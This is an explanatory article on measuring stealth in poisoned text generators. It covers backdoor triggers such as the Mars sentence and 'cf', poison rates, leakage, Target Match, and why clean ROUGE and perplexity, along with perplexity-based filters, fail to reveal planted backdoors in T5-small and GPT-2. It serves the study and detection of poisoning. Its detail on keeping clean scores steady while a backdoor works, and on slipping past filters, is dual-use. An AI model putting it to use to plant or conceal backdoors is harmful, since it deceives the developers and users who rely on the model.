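# Clean-data ROUGE and perplexity as measures of stealth in poisoned text generators, and what they miss

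## What clean ROUGE and clean perplexity measure, and why poisoned models are scored with them

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants altered examples in a machine-learning model's training set, and a developer who doesn't notice them trains a model that misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, lists data poisoning alongside model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training process itself. Text generators, the language models that write summaries, continue documents and answer questions, give attackers many opportunities. Their developers train them on more text than anyone could audit, and other people then fine-tune them (train them further for particular jobs) on smaller datasets that often come from third parties.

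Many poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the attacker intends to appear only when the input contains a certain word, phrase or topic, called the trigger. An input without the trigger is called clean. *Turning Generative Models Degenerate* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from news summarisation. The original article is about a Welsh charity, Prison Link Cymru, and its difficulty in housing people who leave prison. The correct one-sentence summary reports the charity's view that Wales needs more housing for them. To poison this pair, the attacker adds a sentence about Mars to the top of the article and replaces the summary with a passage on tumour lysis syndrome, a complication of cancer. A model trained on enough such pairs, mixed in with thousands of ordinary ones, learns to summarise clean articles normally and to write about tumour lysis whenever the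 Mars sentence appears.

The medical passage is the target output, the text the attacker wants the model to produce when the trigger is present. Jiang and colleagues chose it because its rare terms are easy to spot in a model's output. A real attacker might prefer to insert insults or set every number in a summary to zero. The poison rate is the share of the training data the attacker planted, so 5 planted pairs and 95 ordinary ones make a rate of 5%. Training on this mix produces a poisoned model. Researchers usually want a matched clean model to compare it with, trained the same way but without the planted examples.

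The attacker wants the model to produce the target output on triggered inputs and normal output on clean ones. A backdoor that spoiled ordinary summaries would draw attention, and nobody would deploy the model. Vassilev and colleagues' definition of a trojan, a near-synonym for a backdoor, also requires a trigger that is rare in normal use, since a common one would keep setting off the planted behaviour and make users suspicious. Jiang and colleagues make the metric part of the definition of success, because they say that outputs on clean inputs should match those of an unpoisoned model "as measured in task-specific metrics". An attack can therefore meet this aim and still change clean outputs in ways the metric does not capture.

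### Why free text has no clean accuracy

Researchers first studied backdoors in classifiers, models that pick one label from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Two measures describe a poisoned classifier well. Clean accuracy is the fraction of clean test inputs that it labels correctly, and attack success rate is the fraction of triggered test inputs to which it gives the attacker's label. Each prediction either matches the relevant label or does not, so both measures are averages of zeros and ones.

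The same two counts work for a text generator if its answers are short enough to mark right or wrong. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The planted examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and agree with whatever the user suggested. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the poisoned model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88.

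A summary or a continued paragraph has no single correct answer. Two good summaries of the prison-housing article could share only a few words, and the same model may write a different one each time it runs. Requiring an exact match with a reference text would therefore reject nearly every good summary. Attack success is also a matter of degree, because a triggered output may contain half of the target passage, or the target passage after a few sentences of ordinary text.

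Researchers have responded by replacing the yes-or-no count with a graded score. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), which collects 65 papers on such attacks, defines this score in general form. Its success function gives each triggered test input a value from 0 to 1, and attack success is the average of those values. It replaces clean accuracy with a "clean performance metric", which is the average over clean test inputs of whatever score suits the task. That score is usually ROUGE for summarisation and perplexity for text completion. Jiang and colleagues used the same pairing in their experiments on the small models T5-small and GPT-2.

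### ROUGE

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), introduced in 2004, compares a generated summary with a reference summary, usually written by a person, and measures how much their wording overlaps. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A repeated word counts as shared only as many times as it appears in both texts.

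Each variant yields three numbers:

- precision = shared units ÷ units in the generated summary
- recall = shared units ÷ units in the reference summary
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A unit is a word for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, and a pair of words for ROUGE-2. Precision falls when a summary contains words that the reference lacks, and recall falls when it omits words that the reference contains. A rambling summary can therefore have high recall, and a two-word summary can have perfect precision if both words are in the reference. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so most papers report it.

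If the reference is "The charity wants more housing for former prisoners" and the model writes "The charity says former prisoners need housing", the two sentences share five words: *the*, *charity*, *housing*, *former* and *prisoners*. The generated sentence has seven words and the reference has eight, so ROUGE-1 precision is 5/7 (0.71), recall is 5/8 (0.63), and F1 is 0.67. The other variants give lower values for this pair because they also depend on word order.

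| Variant | Shared units | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 5 words | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2 pairs (*the charity*, *former prisoners*) | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-L | 4 words in order (*the charity … former prisoners*) | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0.53 |

The generated sentence is a fair summary, but its ROUGE-2 is 0.31. A ROUGE score means little on its own, partly because it measures shared words, not shared meaning. It is informative when compared with another model's score on the same articles and references. Clean ROUGE, which some papers write as C-ROUGE, is the average ROUGE of a model's summaries of clean inputs. For a poisoned model, the relevant comparison is with the matched clean model's score.

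That comparison only works if the researcher scores both models with the same software and settings. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) measured how much the settings alone can change ROUGE by scoring the same summaries, each the first three sentences of a news article, under different settings. Stemming, which reduces words to a common root so that *house* and *housing* can match, raised ROUGE-1 by 1.68 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Reporting recall instead of F1 raised it by 10.88 points, and omitting sentence breaks lowered ROUGE-L by 11.17. The five leading models on the same dataset differed from one another by an average of 0.50 points of ROUGE-1.

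Only 5% of the 2,834 papers in Grusky's review listed their ROUGE settings, so comparing a poisoned summariser's score with one from another paper tells a reader little about whether the summariser is normal. A gap of one or two points could come from the poison or from a difference in stemming. Within a single study, the problem mostly disappears if the same script scored both models.

### Perplexity

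Perplexity does not require the model to write anything. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next token, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. To compute perplexity, a researcher takes an existing text, feeds it to the model piece by piece, and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the text has N tokens and the model gave them the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

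perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, the negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 2.079 and 1.386. Their average is 1.386, and the exponential of that is a perplexity of 4.

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines the same quantity without logarithms, as the Nth root of the inverse of the text's probability. The four probabilities above multiply to 1/256, whose inverse is 256, and the fourth root of 256 is again 4. Text becomes less probable as it grows longer, so without the root a long document would score worse than a short one just because of its length.

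A perplexity of 4 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. Lower values mean better prediction. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text in that language. A model that gives *red* a probability of 80% and the other two colours 10% each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". On a test set of 1.5 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, a model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962, one that also used the preceding word had 170, and one that used the two preceding words had 109.

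Clean perplexity, or C-Perplexity, is a model's perplexity on clean text that it did not see in training. If the test text has leaked into the training data, the value is too low. Jurafsky and Martin also warn that two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, because perplexity is an average per token and different vocabularies split the same text into different tokens. A poisoned model and its matched clean model normally start from the same base model and so share a vocabulary.

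Their other caution, which is more relevant to poisoning, is that better perplexity usually goes with better performance on real tasks but does not guarantee it. They advise confirming any improvement in perplexity by testing the model on the task itself. Clean perplexity is a less direct measure of behaviour than clean ROUGE, which at least scores text that the model wrote. Clean perplexity measures how well the model predicts someone else's text, so a researcher can compute it without reading any of the model's output.

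### Three quantities with one name

Papers on poisoning use the word "perplexity" for at least three measurements. These measurements differ in which model supplies the probabilities and which text it scores.

| Text | Model that supplies the probabilities | What the attacker hopes for |
|---|---|---|
| Clean held-out text | The poisoned model | A value close to the matched clean model's |
| Planted training examples | A separate reference model | A value close to that of ordinary text |
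| Text that the poisoned model generates | Usually a separate reference model | An ordinary value on clean prompts; after the trigger, whatever the target output implies |

Only the poisoned model's perplexity on clean text is clean perplexity.

Perplexity on planted examples measures how natural the attacker's text looks, and mainly defenders use it. If a reference model assigns a training example very low probability, the example may have been tampered with, and a developer can discard it before training. Jiang and colleagues tested a filter of this kind against their own attacks, and it missed most of the planted examples. Defenders can also check inputs this way once the model is in use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, describe ONION, a defence that deletes each word of an input in turn and checks whether perplexity drops sharply. A stray "cf" in the middle of a sentence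 makes the whole sentence improbable, so deleting it lowers perplexity sharply, and ONION treats such words as likely triggers.

Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that flags any sentence whose perplexity is unusual compared with a clean dataset. With rare words as triggers and questions from the CommonsenseQA benchmark, the rule flagged all of the triggered cases and 98.75% of the clean ones, so it could barely distinguish the two in that test. None of these results measures clean perplexity, which depends on how well the finished model predicts clean text. The fluency of a planted example does not determine whether it damages those predictions.

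High perplexity in generated output can mean that the attack worked. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) uses gibberish as the target output in its pretraining experiments and measures attack success by how much perplexity increases when the trigger is present. The attacker wants that increase to be large, but does not want clean perplexity to rise.

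*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports two of the quantities in neighbouring columns. The models in that study fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. "Val PPL" is the poisoned model's own perplexity on validation text, which for this type of model is computed from a bound on the probability instead of the exact value. "Gen PPL" is the perplexity that a different model, GPT-2-Large, assigns to text the poisoned model produced without a prompt. A clean model from the same setup, trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-103, has a "gen PPL" of about 11.74. This number measures how predictable the model's writing is to GPT-2-Large, not the model's clean perplexity.

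### What researchers mean by stealth

The word "stealth" is also used inconsistently. Fendley and colleagues found that some authors used it for planted data that is difficult to detect, some for a low poison rate, and some for unchanged performance on clean inputs. Others used it for a "clean-label" attack, in which a human would accept the output of every planted example as correct. For clean ROUGE and clean perplexity, three senses need to be distinguished: unchanged clean scores, low leakage, and planted examples that look natural.

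Recent work often treats clean scores as a measure of stealth. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train and share in place of whole models. Under the heading of stealth, it reports that clean accuracy stayed between 0.945 and 0.968 however many examples the attacker planted. A defender running a standard accuracy report would see no meaningful difference between a clean adapter and one with 50 planted examples, even though the backdoor was at full strength by then.

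Leakage is the appearance of the planted behaviour on clean inputs, and keeping it low is a separate achievement from scoring well on clean data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) uses "stealthiness on clean inputs" to mean low leakage, and counts how often the attacker's payload appears without the trigger. On one set of clean prompts, a few models produced the payload straight after pretraining, in at most 0.02% of samples, and the rate was 0.0% at every later stage of training. The paper measures capability separately, and at each stage the poisoned models matched clean models trained through the same pipeline without poison.

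A simple calculation shows why one cannot stand in for the other. If a summariser with an average ROUGE-1 of 30 starts to produce the tumour passage on one clean article in a hundred, and those summaries score about zero, the average drops to 29.7. That is a smaller change than Grusky got by turning on stemming, but someone reading the summaries would notice the first such case at once. A leak that adds a short phrase to an otherwise good summary would change the average even less.

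The naturalness of the planted examples is a property of the training data and can be measured before any poisoned model exists. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of attacks on Hindi classifiers, measures it by the change in perplexity that the trigger causes, the similarity in meaning between the original and altered text, and the number of new grammatical errors. Its methods also call high clean accuracy "essential for maintaining stealth", so the paper uses "stealth" in two senses.

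The review by Fendley and colleagues distinguishes input stealthiness, which is how well the poisoned data escapes detection, from model stealthiness, which is how well the poisoned model does. Input stealthiness averages a score for how natural each poisoned example looks. No single score is enough, because grammar, fluency and meaning can each reveal a poisoned example. Model stealthiness is the output of a detector that examines the model's behaviour or internal activations and gives a value closer to 1 the less poisoned the model looks. The review lists clean performance as a separate metric, so under its definitions clean ROUGE and clean perplexity do not measure stealthiness. The list has no entry for leakage, which fits best under model stealthiness because a reviewer could detect it by observing the model's behaviour.

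These properties can diverge widely, as the Mars attack shows. Its trigger is a grammatical English sentence, so it would pass a grammar check that a string of repeated "cf" would fail. But anyone who read a planted pair in full would see a medical passage offered as the summary of an article on housing. The attack also maps many different inputs to the same output, which the review gives as an example of low model stealthiness.

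Wang and colleagues built a detector that exploits that weakness. They found that a poisoned model generates a fixed target with unusually steady confidence, so their method flags an output when more than ten consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. In most of their tests, it caught nearly all triggered outputs with few false alarms. This behavior may not affect the model's clean ROUGE, because it occurs when the trigger is present and clean ROUGE is computed on inputs without the trigger.

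### From a clean score to a claim of stealth

Despite these distinctions, many studies base their claim of stealth at least partly on the clean score. They infer that an attack is hard to notice if the poisoned model's clean ROUGE or clean perplexity is close to that of a matched clean model. The inference has a sensible starting point, since a visible drop in the score can expose the attacker or at least lose them a victim. Jiang and colleagues argue that a model that does badly on clean samples is less likely to be deployed, which would defeat the attack.

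Using these scores to show stealth requires the opposite inference, that if the score does not drop there is nothing to notice, and this rests on two more assumptions. The first is that a similar score means similar behaviour on clean inputs. For clean ROUGE, this depends on how much of a summary's character is captured by its overlap with a reference. For clean perplexity, it depends on how closely a model's predictions of other people's text match what it writes itself. The second assumption is that the defender checks only the clean score. A defender who reads outputs, inspects the training data or runs a detector on the model could still find the backdoor, and a clean score does not indicate how those checks would turn out.

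Researchers have the training data with and without the poison, so they can train a matched clean model for comparison. A defender who downloads a finished model from a public repository usually has only the model and whatever scores its uploader chose to publish. They might miss a drop of several ROUGE points that a researcher would count as a failure of stealth.

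## Poisoned T5-small and GPT-2: steady clean scores beside attack success and leakage

Judging poisoned text generators by clean ROUGE and clean perplexity goes back largely to two papers by one group at IBM Research and Carnegie Mellon University. *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2023) presented the method at a workshop on backdoors, and a longer 2024 paper by Jiang and colleagues, the source of the Mars attack, extended it. When the group began, they knew of only two earlier backdoor attacks on models that generate text. One team had measured success by the toxicity of the output, and the other had used only BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation. Jiang and colleagues found no established measures for such attacks, so they proposed clean ROUGE for summarisers, clean perplexity for text completion, and a count of the attacker's phrases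 for both.

Both papers attack T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters, and GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Both models are tiny by today's standards. Gemma2-27B, which later researchers used only to compute perplexities, has 27 billion parameters, about 450 times as many as T5-small. The attack success rates may not hold for models of that size. ROUGE averages over clean inputs in the same way whatever the model's size, so that part of the evidence is less dated.

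### The design

The experiments use two datasets for each task.

| Dataset | Text | Task and model | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| billsum | US Congressional bills | Summarisation, T5-small | 18,949 | 3,269 |
| xsum | News articles with one-sentence summaries | Summarisation, T5-small | 56,670 | 11,334 |
| wikitext | Wikipedia articles | Completion, GPT-2 | 9,321 | 1,102 |
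| aeslc | Emails between Enron employees | Completion, GPT-2 | 5,884 | 810 |

The attacker can add examples to the fine-tuning data but cannot see the model's parameters or influence the training. The victim then adapts the model by prefix-tuning, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains only a short block of vectors. The block sits in front of the input at every layer, where a written instruction such as "summarise the following passage" might otherwise go. Each position in the block is called a virtual token and corresponds to no actual word. More virtual tokens give the training more numbers to adjust, so the model can fit the fine-tuning data more closely, including anything an attacker has planted there.

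Jiang and colleagues used poison rates of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 10%. Their main trigger is text about Mars, scaled to between 3% and 4% of the average input length. That meant three full sentences for the long bills, one for the news articles, and the phrase "Mars fourth planet" for the emails. They compared it with a single "cf", a rare-word trigger that works well against classifiers, and with "cf" repeated to the length of the Mars text. They placed the trigger at the start of the input, at a random position, or in three pieces scattered through it. The target output is always the passage on tumour lysis syndrome, whose medical terms, such as *hyperkalemia* and *hyperuricemia*, hardly ever occur in the four datasets.

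### Target Match

To count attack success, the researchers chose a set T of target phrases from the target output, 12 of those medical terms in the workshop experiments. For a set D of test inputs,

Target Match = (1 ÷ |D|) × Σ (number of target phrases in the model's output for x ÷ |T|)

where the sum runs over every input x in D. An output with all 12 terms contributes 1, an output with three of them contributes 0.25, and an ordinary summary contributes 0. When D consists of triggered inputs, the result measures attack success, and the papers call it Poisoned Target Match or P-Target Match. When D consists of clean inputs, the same formula measures leakage, under the name Clean Target Match or C-Target Match.

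Because the formula averages fractions, a leakage of 10% could mean that one summary in ten contains the whole passage or that four in ten contain a quarter of the terms. The first is probably true for billsum. In one of the workshop experiments, Jiang and colleagues also counted the triggered outputs that reproduced the target passage almost word for word (ROUGE-1 above 0.8 against it). These made up 63.2% of outputs, the same figure as Target Match, so the model either wrote the passage or left it out.

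They considered measuring attack success by ROUGE against the target output, which worked well enough for summaries. It failed for text completion because the model tends to finish the interrupted sentence before it starts the medical passage. In one wikitext experiment, the triggered outputs contained 97.6% of the target phrases but had a ROUGE-1 of only 0.21 because of the other text around those phrases.

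Both papers describe clean scores as one measure of stealth, on the grounds that a stealthy attack leaves clean performance unchanged. In their results, though, they label clean ROUGE and perplexity as performance, and only leakage as "stealthiness". Readers who take only the clean scores from these papers therefore miss leakage, the measure Jiang and colleagues relied on to judge stealth.

### Stronger backdoors, similar clean scores

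The central experiment in the 2024 paper holds the poison rate at 5%, puts the Mars text at the start of the input, and increases the number of virtual tokens from 20 to 80.

| Dataset | Attack success as virtual tokens increase | Clean score over the same range |
|---|---|---|
| billsum | From about 20% to near 100% | ROUGE-1 stays between 0.43 and 0.46 |
| wikitext | From about 20% to 80% | Perplexity stays between 25 and 26 |
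| aeslc | From 0% to almost 100% | Perplexity improves from above 28 to 25 |

On billsum, attack success was already close to 100% with a little over 40 virtual tokens, and leakage was almost zero. The xsum summariser's clean ROUGE-1 rose slightly over the range, from 0.25 to about 0.26. Clean scores alone would not have shown which billsum model wrote about tumours on a fifth of triggered bills and which did so on nearly all of them.

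The aeslc result is a stronger reason not to treat a good clean score as reassuring. A buyer choosing among these email models by clean perplexity would have picked one with a strong backdoor over one with no working backdoor. The poison probably did not cause the improvement in perplexity. When Jiang and colleagues prefix-tuned GPT-2 on unpoisoned emails in the workshop experiments, perplexity also fell, from 27.39 with 20 virtual tokens to 26.60 with 50. Extra capacity helps the model both fit the clean emails and associate the trigger with the target output.

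Shortening the trigger had a similar effect. When Jiang and colleagues cut the repeated-"cf" trigger to a quarter of its length, attack success on wikitext and aeslc dropped to almost nothing, but clean perplexity and leakage barely changed.

On billsum, clean ROUGE varied with trigger length. The shortest trigger gave the lowest clean ROUGE, the most leakage and the least attack success, while the longest gave the highest clean ROUGE and the most successful attack. When the trigger is too weak a cue, the model apparently produces the target output on clean inputs too, which damages its ordinary summaries. A defender who rejected the summariser with the lowest clean ROUGE would therefore have rejected the one least useful to the attacker.

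### What the unpoisoned control adds

All these comparisons are between poisoned models. Showing that poisoning left the clean score unchanged requires a matched clean model, and the 2024 paper discusses no unpoisoned run. Jiang and colleagues require a poisoned model's ROUGE score on clean data to be "comparable" to a clean model's, but they don't say how far apart comparable scores can be.

The workshop paper does include an unpoisoned billsum model, which had a ROUGE-1 of 0.490 with 50 virtual tokens. Compared with that score, the 2024 range of 0.43 to 0.46 would be a loss of three to six points on the 0-to-100 scale. But the group trained its summarisers for 20 epochs (passes through the data) in 2023 and 10 in 2024, which could account for some of the gap, so the 2023 controls are properly matched only to the 2023 poisoned models. The next table shows some of those 2023 results for prefix-tuning,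 with 50 virtual tokens on billsum and 20 on wikitext.

| Dataset and clean measure | Position of the Mars text | Poison rate | Clean score | Attack success | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| billsum, ROUGE-1 | No trigger (control) | 0% | 0.490 | 0% | 0% |
| billsum, ROUGE-1 | Start | 1% | 0.463 | 98.5% | 0.17% |
| billsum, ROUGE-1 | Start | 10% | 0.457 | 99.7% | 0.15% |
| billsum, ROUGE-1 | Random | 1% | 0.470 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
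| billsum, ROUGE-1 | Random | 10% | 0.457 | 63.2% | 4.4% |
| wikitext, perplexity | No trigger (control) | 0% | 25.54 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| wikitext, perplexity | Start | 1% | 25.52 | 16.0% | 0.01% |
| wikitext, perplexity | Start | 10% | 25.52 | 82.5% | 3.4% |
| wikitext, perplexity | Random | 1% | 25.59 | 21.8% | 0.01% |
| wikitext, perplexity | Random | 10% | 25.60 | 96.5% | 4.5% |

Clean perplexity on wikitext barely changes under poisoning, as an attacker would hope. In these rows it differs from the control by at most 0.06, and the model that leaked 3.4% of the target phrases scored marginally better than the unpoisoned one. It is hard to say how large a difference chance alone would produce. Jiang and colleagues ran each experiment three times, but the standard deviation of clean perplexity on wikitext is zero to four decimal places, which suggests that the three runs were nearly identical.

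Clean ROUGE on billsum fell by two to three points. Jiang and colleagues call the loss marginal, which seems too mild given that the five leading summarisers on one news dataset in Grusky's comparison of settings were half a point apart on average. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights, clean ROUGE on xsum fell nearly as much, from 0.326 to 0.298 at a poison rate of 1%.

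It is less clear that the backdoor caused these losses. Almost all of the drop comes between 0% and 1% poison, and raising the rate to 10% adds little. With prefix-tuning on xsum and the trigger at the start, clean ROUGE-1 was 0.271 for the control and 0.260 at a poison rate of 1%, where the attack succeeded on only 0.01% of triggered articles. At 10% the attack succeeded on 99.9% of them, and clean ROUGE-1 was still 0.260. If the backdoor were responsible, the model without a working one should have scored closer to the control. Some other difference between the control run and the poisoned runs may have contributed, although the paper does not identify one.

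The lowest clean ROUGE-1 in the workshop's billsum experiments, 0.442, also came from a failed attack. It used a single "cf" as the trigger, a 10% poison rate and prefix-tuning, and the model hardly ever produced the target output. With full fine-tuning, the same trigger and poison rate made the model produce the target passage for every triggered bill. That model's clean ROUGE-1 was 0.550, slightly above the fully fine-tuned control's 0.546. On billsum, then, the rare-word trigger failed only with prefix-tuning, which limits the 2024 paper's conclusion that such triggers do not work against text generators.

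Ordinary training choices can change ROUGE about as much as the poison did. In the workshop experiments, an unpoisoned billsum model with only 30 virtual tokens scored 0.470, while the poisoned models with 50 virtual tokens scored between 0.454 and 0.471. A defender who downloaded a poisoned model and measured 0.47 could reasonably attribute the score to modest training settings.

### A leak that keeps a ROUGE score of 0.87

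Jiang and colleagues constructed two examples to show why they count leakage separately. In the first, the attacker wants every triggered summary to begin with "The following news is fake:" and then continue as normal. The poisoned model leaks by putting those words before its summary of a clean article about housing for people leaving prison. The rest of the summary is identical to the reference.

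The reference has 17 words and the leaked summary has 22. All 17 reference words appear in the summary, so recall is 17/17 and precision is 17/22. ROUGE-1 is therefore

F1 = 2 × 17 ÷ (22 + 17) = 34/39 = 0.87

which is far above what any of the summarisers in either paper achieves on average. C-Target Match, with "The following news is fake" as the target phrase, is 1.0 for the same summary. One number describes an excellent summary and the other a complete leak.

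In the second example, the reference mentions the first race of the modern Olympics, in 1896, and the men's 100-metre sprint. The leaked version changes the facts by replacing both numbers with 0.1234, and leaves every other word alone. Jiang and colleagues again give a ROUGE-1 of 0.87. The score stays high because ROUGE-1 gives a wrong date the same weight as a missing "the". The figure is correct if the scoring software splits "0.1234" at the decimal point and "men's" at the apostrophe, which makes 20 shared tokens out of 24 in the leaked version and 22 in the reference.

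Both examples assume that the model would otherwise have reproduced the reference word for word, but T5-small's summaries are far less accurate than that. The paper includes a real output from a poisoned xsum model for a clean article about a programmer who bought a failing comedy club in Texas and made it profitable. The model's summary began "The US comedy club is a new golden age" and credited the claim to a report. This is close to nonsense, but the full summary shares seven words with the reference, counting repeats (*the* and *a* twice each, *comedy*, *club* and *in*). The two texts are 22 and 27 words long, so the summary's ROUGE-1 is 14/49, or 0.29, slightly above the unpoisoned xsum model's average of 0.27 in the workshop experiments.

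For a more realistic version of the "fake news" leak, suppose that an ordinary 20-word summary shares six words with a 20-word reference, which gives a ROUGE-1 of 12/40, or 0.30. Adding the five-word phrase, with no words that match the reference, lowers the score to 12/45, or 0.27. If the model put the phrase in front of every clean summary in the test set, the average would fall by about 0.03, roughly the loss on xsum under full fine-tuning, where measured leakage was zero. On this arithmetic, even a researcher with a matched clean model could confuse a summariser that adds the phrase to every summary with one that leaks nothing.

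### How averaging dilutes a leak

Replacing the whole summary does far more damage to a single score, but averaging hides the damage when leaks are rare, as in the earlier example of one leak in a hundred articles. In general, if a summariser has a mean ROUGE-1 of 0.45 and a fraction q of its summaries drop to zero, the new mean is

0.45 × (1 − q)

The mean falls from 0.45 to 0.4455 with q at 1%, and to 0.405 with q at 10%. The first drop would be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs; in the workshop's billsum experiments with prefix-tuning, the standard deviation across three runs was between 0.003 and 0.014. The second drop is visible to anyone who knows the expected score.

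A leaked passage would score slightly above zero, because almost any two English passages share a few common words. The unpoisoned billsum model's summaries had a ROUGE-1 of 0.09 against the tumour passage. If a leaked passage scores about the same against a real summary, each leak lowers that output's score by 0.36 instead of 0.45, and leaks in 10% of outputs lower the mean to 0.414.

The 2024 experiments include a leak of about this size. With a single "cf" as the trigger, a 5% poison rate and more than 40 virtual tokens, leakage on billsum was above 10%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model confused triggered and clean inputs because, although prefix-tuning had taught it the medical passage, one short word in a long bill was too weak a cue for when to write it. They put attack success in the same runs at "around zero", but a model that ignored the trigger should leak and succeed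 equally often, so the actual rate may have been nearer 10%. Clean ROUGE-1 was consistently lower than with the Mars trigger, which leaked almost nothing. Clean ROUGE did reflect this leak, as the arithmetic predicts, but it also fell on xsum with the same trigger, so leakage may not explain the whole difference on billsum.

The workshop results contain a smaller leak that clean ROUGE did not reveal. At a 10% poison rate, two billsum models, one with the trigger at the start and one with it at a random position, both had a clean ROUGE-1 of 0.457, but the first had 0.15% leakage and the second 4.4%. If leaks on billsum are all-or-nothing, as the successful outputs were, the first model wrote about tumour lysis on about five of the 3,269 clean test bills and the second on more than 140. A leak of 4.4% should have lowered the second model's score by about 0.016, but no such drop is visible.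 That model may have summarised the remaining bills slightly better. At a 1% poison rate, when neither model leaked much, the random-position model scored 0.008 higher.

So the formula gives the drop in score that a leak directly causes, not the total change a researcher will see. Other effects of the same size can hide that drop or produce a similar one in a model with no leak.

### Who can compute Target Match

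Target Match requires knowing which phrases were planted. Jiang and colleagues could measure the 4.4% leak because they had chosen the medical passage and knew which strings to search for. A real attacker would also know the strings when checking an attack before release. But a defender examining a suspicious summariser does not know whether to look for *hyperkalemia*, "The following news is fake" or a row of altered numbers.

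The choice of phrases also keeps the count unusually free of false positives. The unpoisoned summarisers never produced the medical terms, and the unpoisoned wikitext model had a Target Match of 0.01%, or roughly one stray term across 1,102 continuations. If an attacker instead inserted common insults or changed every number to zero, the target strings would also appear in innocent text, and the researcher would have to subtract the rate in a matched clean model. Exact matching would also miss a model that expressed the attacker's message in new words each time.

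A defender without the phrases could still read a sample of outputs. If 4.4% of summaries contain a medical passage, a random sample of 50 has about a 90% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.956⁵⁰ = 0.89). At the 0.15% leakage of the start-of-input trigger, the chance falls to about 7%. A medical passage is strange enough for a reader to notice without a list of terms, but a reader could catch a falsified date only by checking the summary against the article.

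Jiang and colleagues also proposed Sneaky Perplexity, which likewise depends on the target output. They append the target output to a clean input and compute the poisoned model's perplexity on the combined text. A high value is supposed to indicate stealth, because it means the model does not expect the target output when the trigger is absent. With full fine-tuning on wikitext, a 1% poison rate and the trigger at the start, Sneaky Perplexity fell from 33.5 in the control to 13.0 in the poisoned model, while clean perplexity barely changed, from 25.67 to 25.70.

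At that poison rate, though, the attack hadn't worked. The model produced 0.1% of the target phrases on triggered inputs and 0.01% on clean ones, the same as the control. Sneaky Perplexity fell anyway, probably because the calculation supplies the true preceding words at every step. A model that has memorised the passage can therefore predict most of it once given the opening, with or without the trigger, even if it would never begin the passage unprompted. The measure seems to detect that the model has seen the planted text many times, which clean perplexity did not reveal, but it gives little information about leakage.

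### Perplexity as a filter on the training data

Jiang and colleagues also used perplexity to test whether a developer could remove the planted examples before training. Their filter comes from CC-Net, a pipeline for cleaning web text. It scores each training example with a 5-gram model, a simple language model that predicts each word from the four before it, and discards the 10% with the highest perplexity. The table gives the share of planted examples that the filter removed at poison rates from 1% to 10%.

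| Training set | Mars text as trigger | Repeated "cf" as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| billsum | 9–10% | 60–70% |
| xsum | 7–9% | 20–21% |
| wikitext | 4–8% | 5–8% |
| aeslc | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Discarding 10% of the examples at random would catch about 10% of the planted ones. The 5-gram filter therefore did no better than chance against the Mars text in bills and news, and worse than chance in Wikipedia text and emails. The planted emails must have been more predictable under the 5-gram model than most of the genuine ones. Repeated "cf" stood out clearly in the bills but barely elsewhere, even though the trigger made up a similar share of the input in all four datasets. This may be because bills use such uniform language that a small disturbance moves an example to the top of the ranking, whereas office emails vary widely.

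Even if the filter catches 70% of planted examples, most of what it discards can be genuine. At a 1% poison rate, billsum has about 190 planted examples, and the filter would discard some 1,900 examples to remove about 130 of them, so more than 90% of the discarded examples would be genuine. At a 10% poison rate, planted examples would still make up about 3.3% of the remaining data. That is more than the 1% that was enough for 98.5% attack success on billsum in the workshop experiments, with the Mars text at the start. Jiang and colleagues evaluated the filter only by the share of planted examples it caught, and did not train a new model on the filtered data to see whether the backdoor survived.

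They suggested that a more powerful language model might filter better but would need more computation. Later results give little support for this when the planted text is fluent. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the planted, biased responses had an average perplexity of 7.8 under Gemma2-27B, compared with 14.1 for benign responses in the same training set. A filter that discards high-perplexity text would therefore remove the benign responses first.

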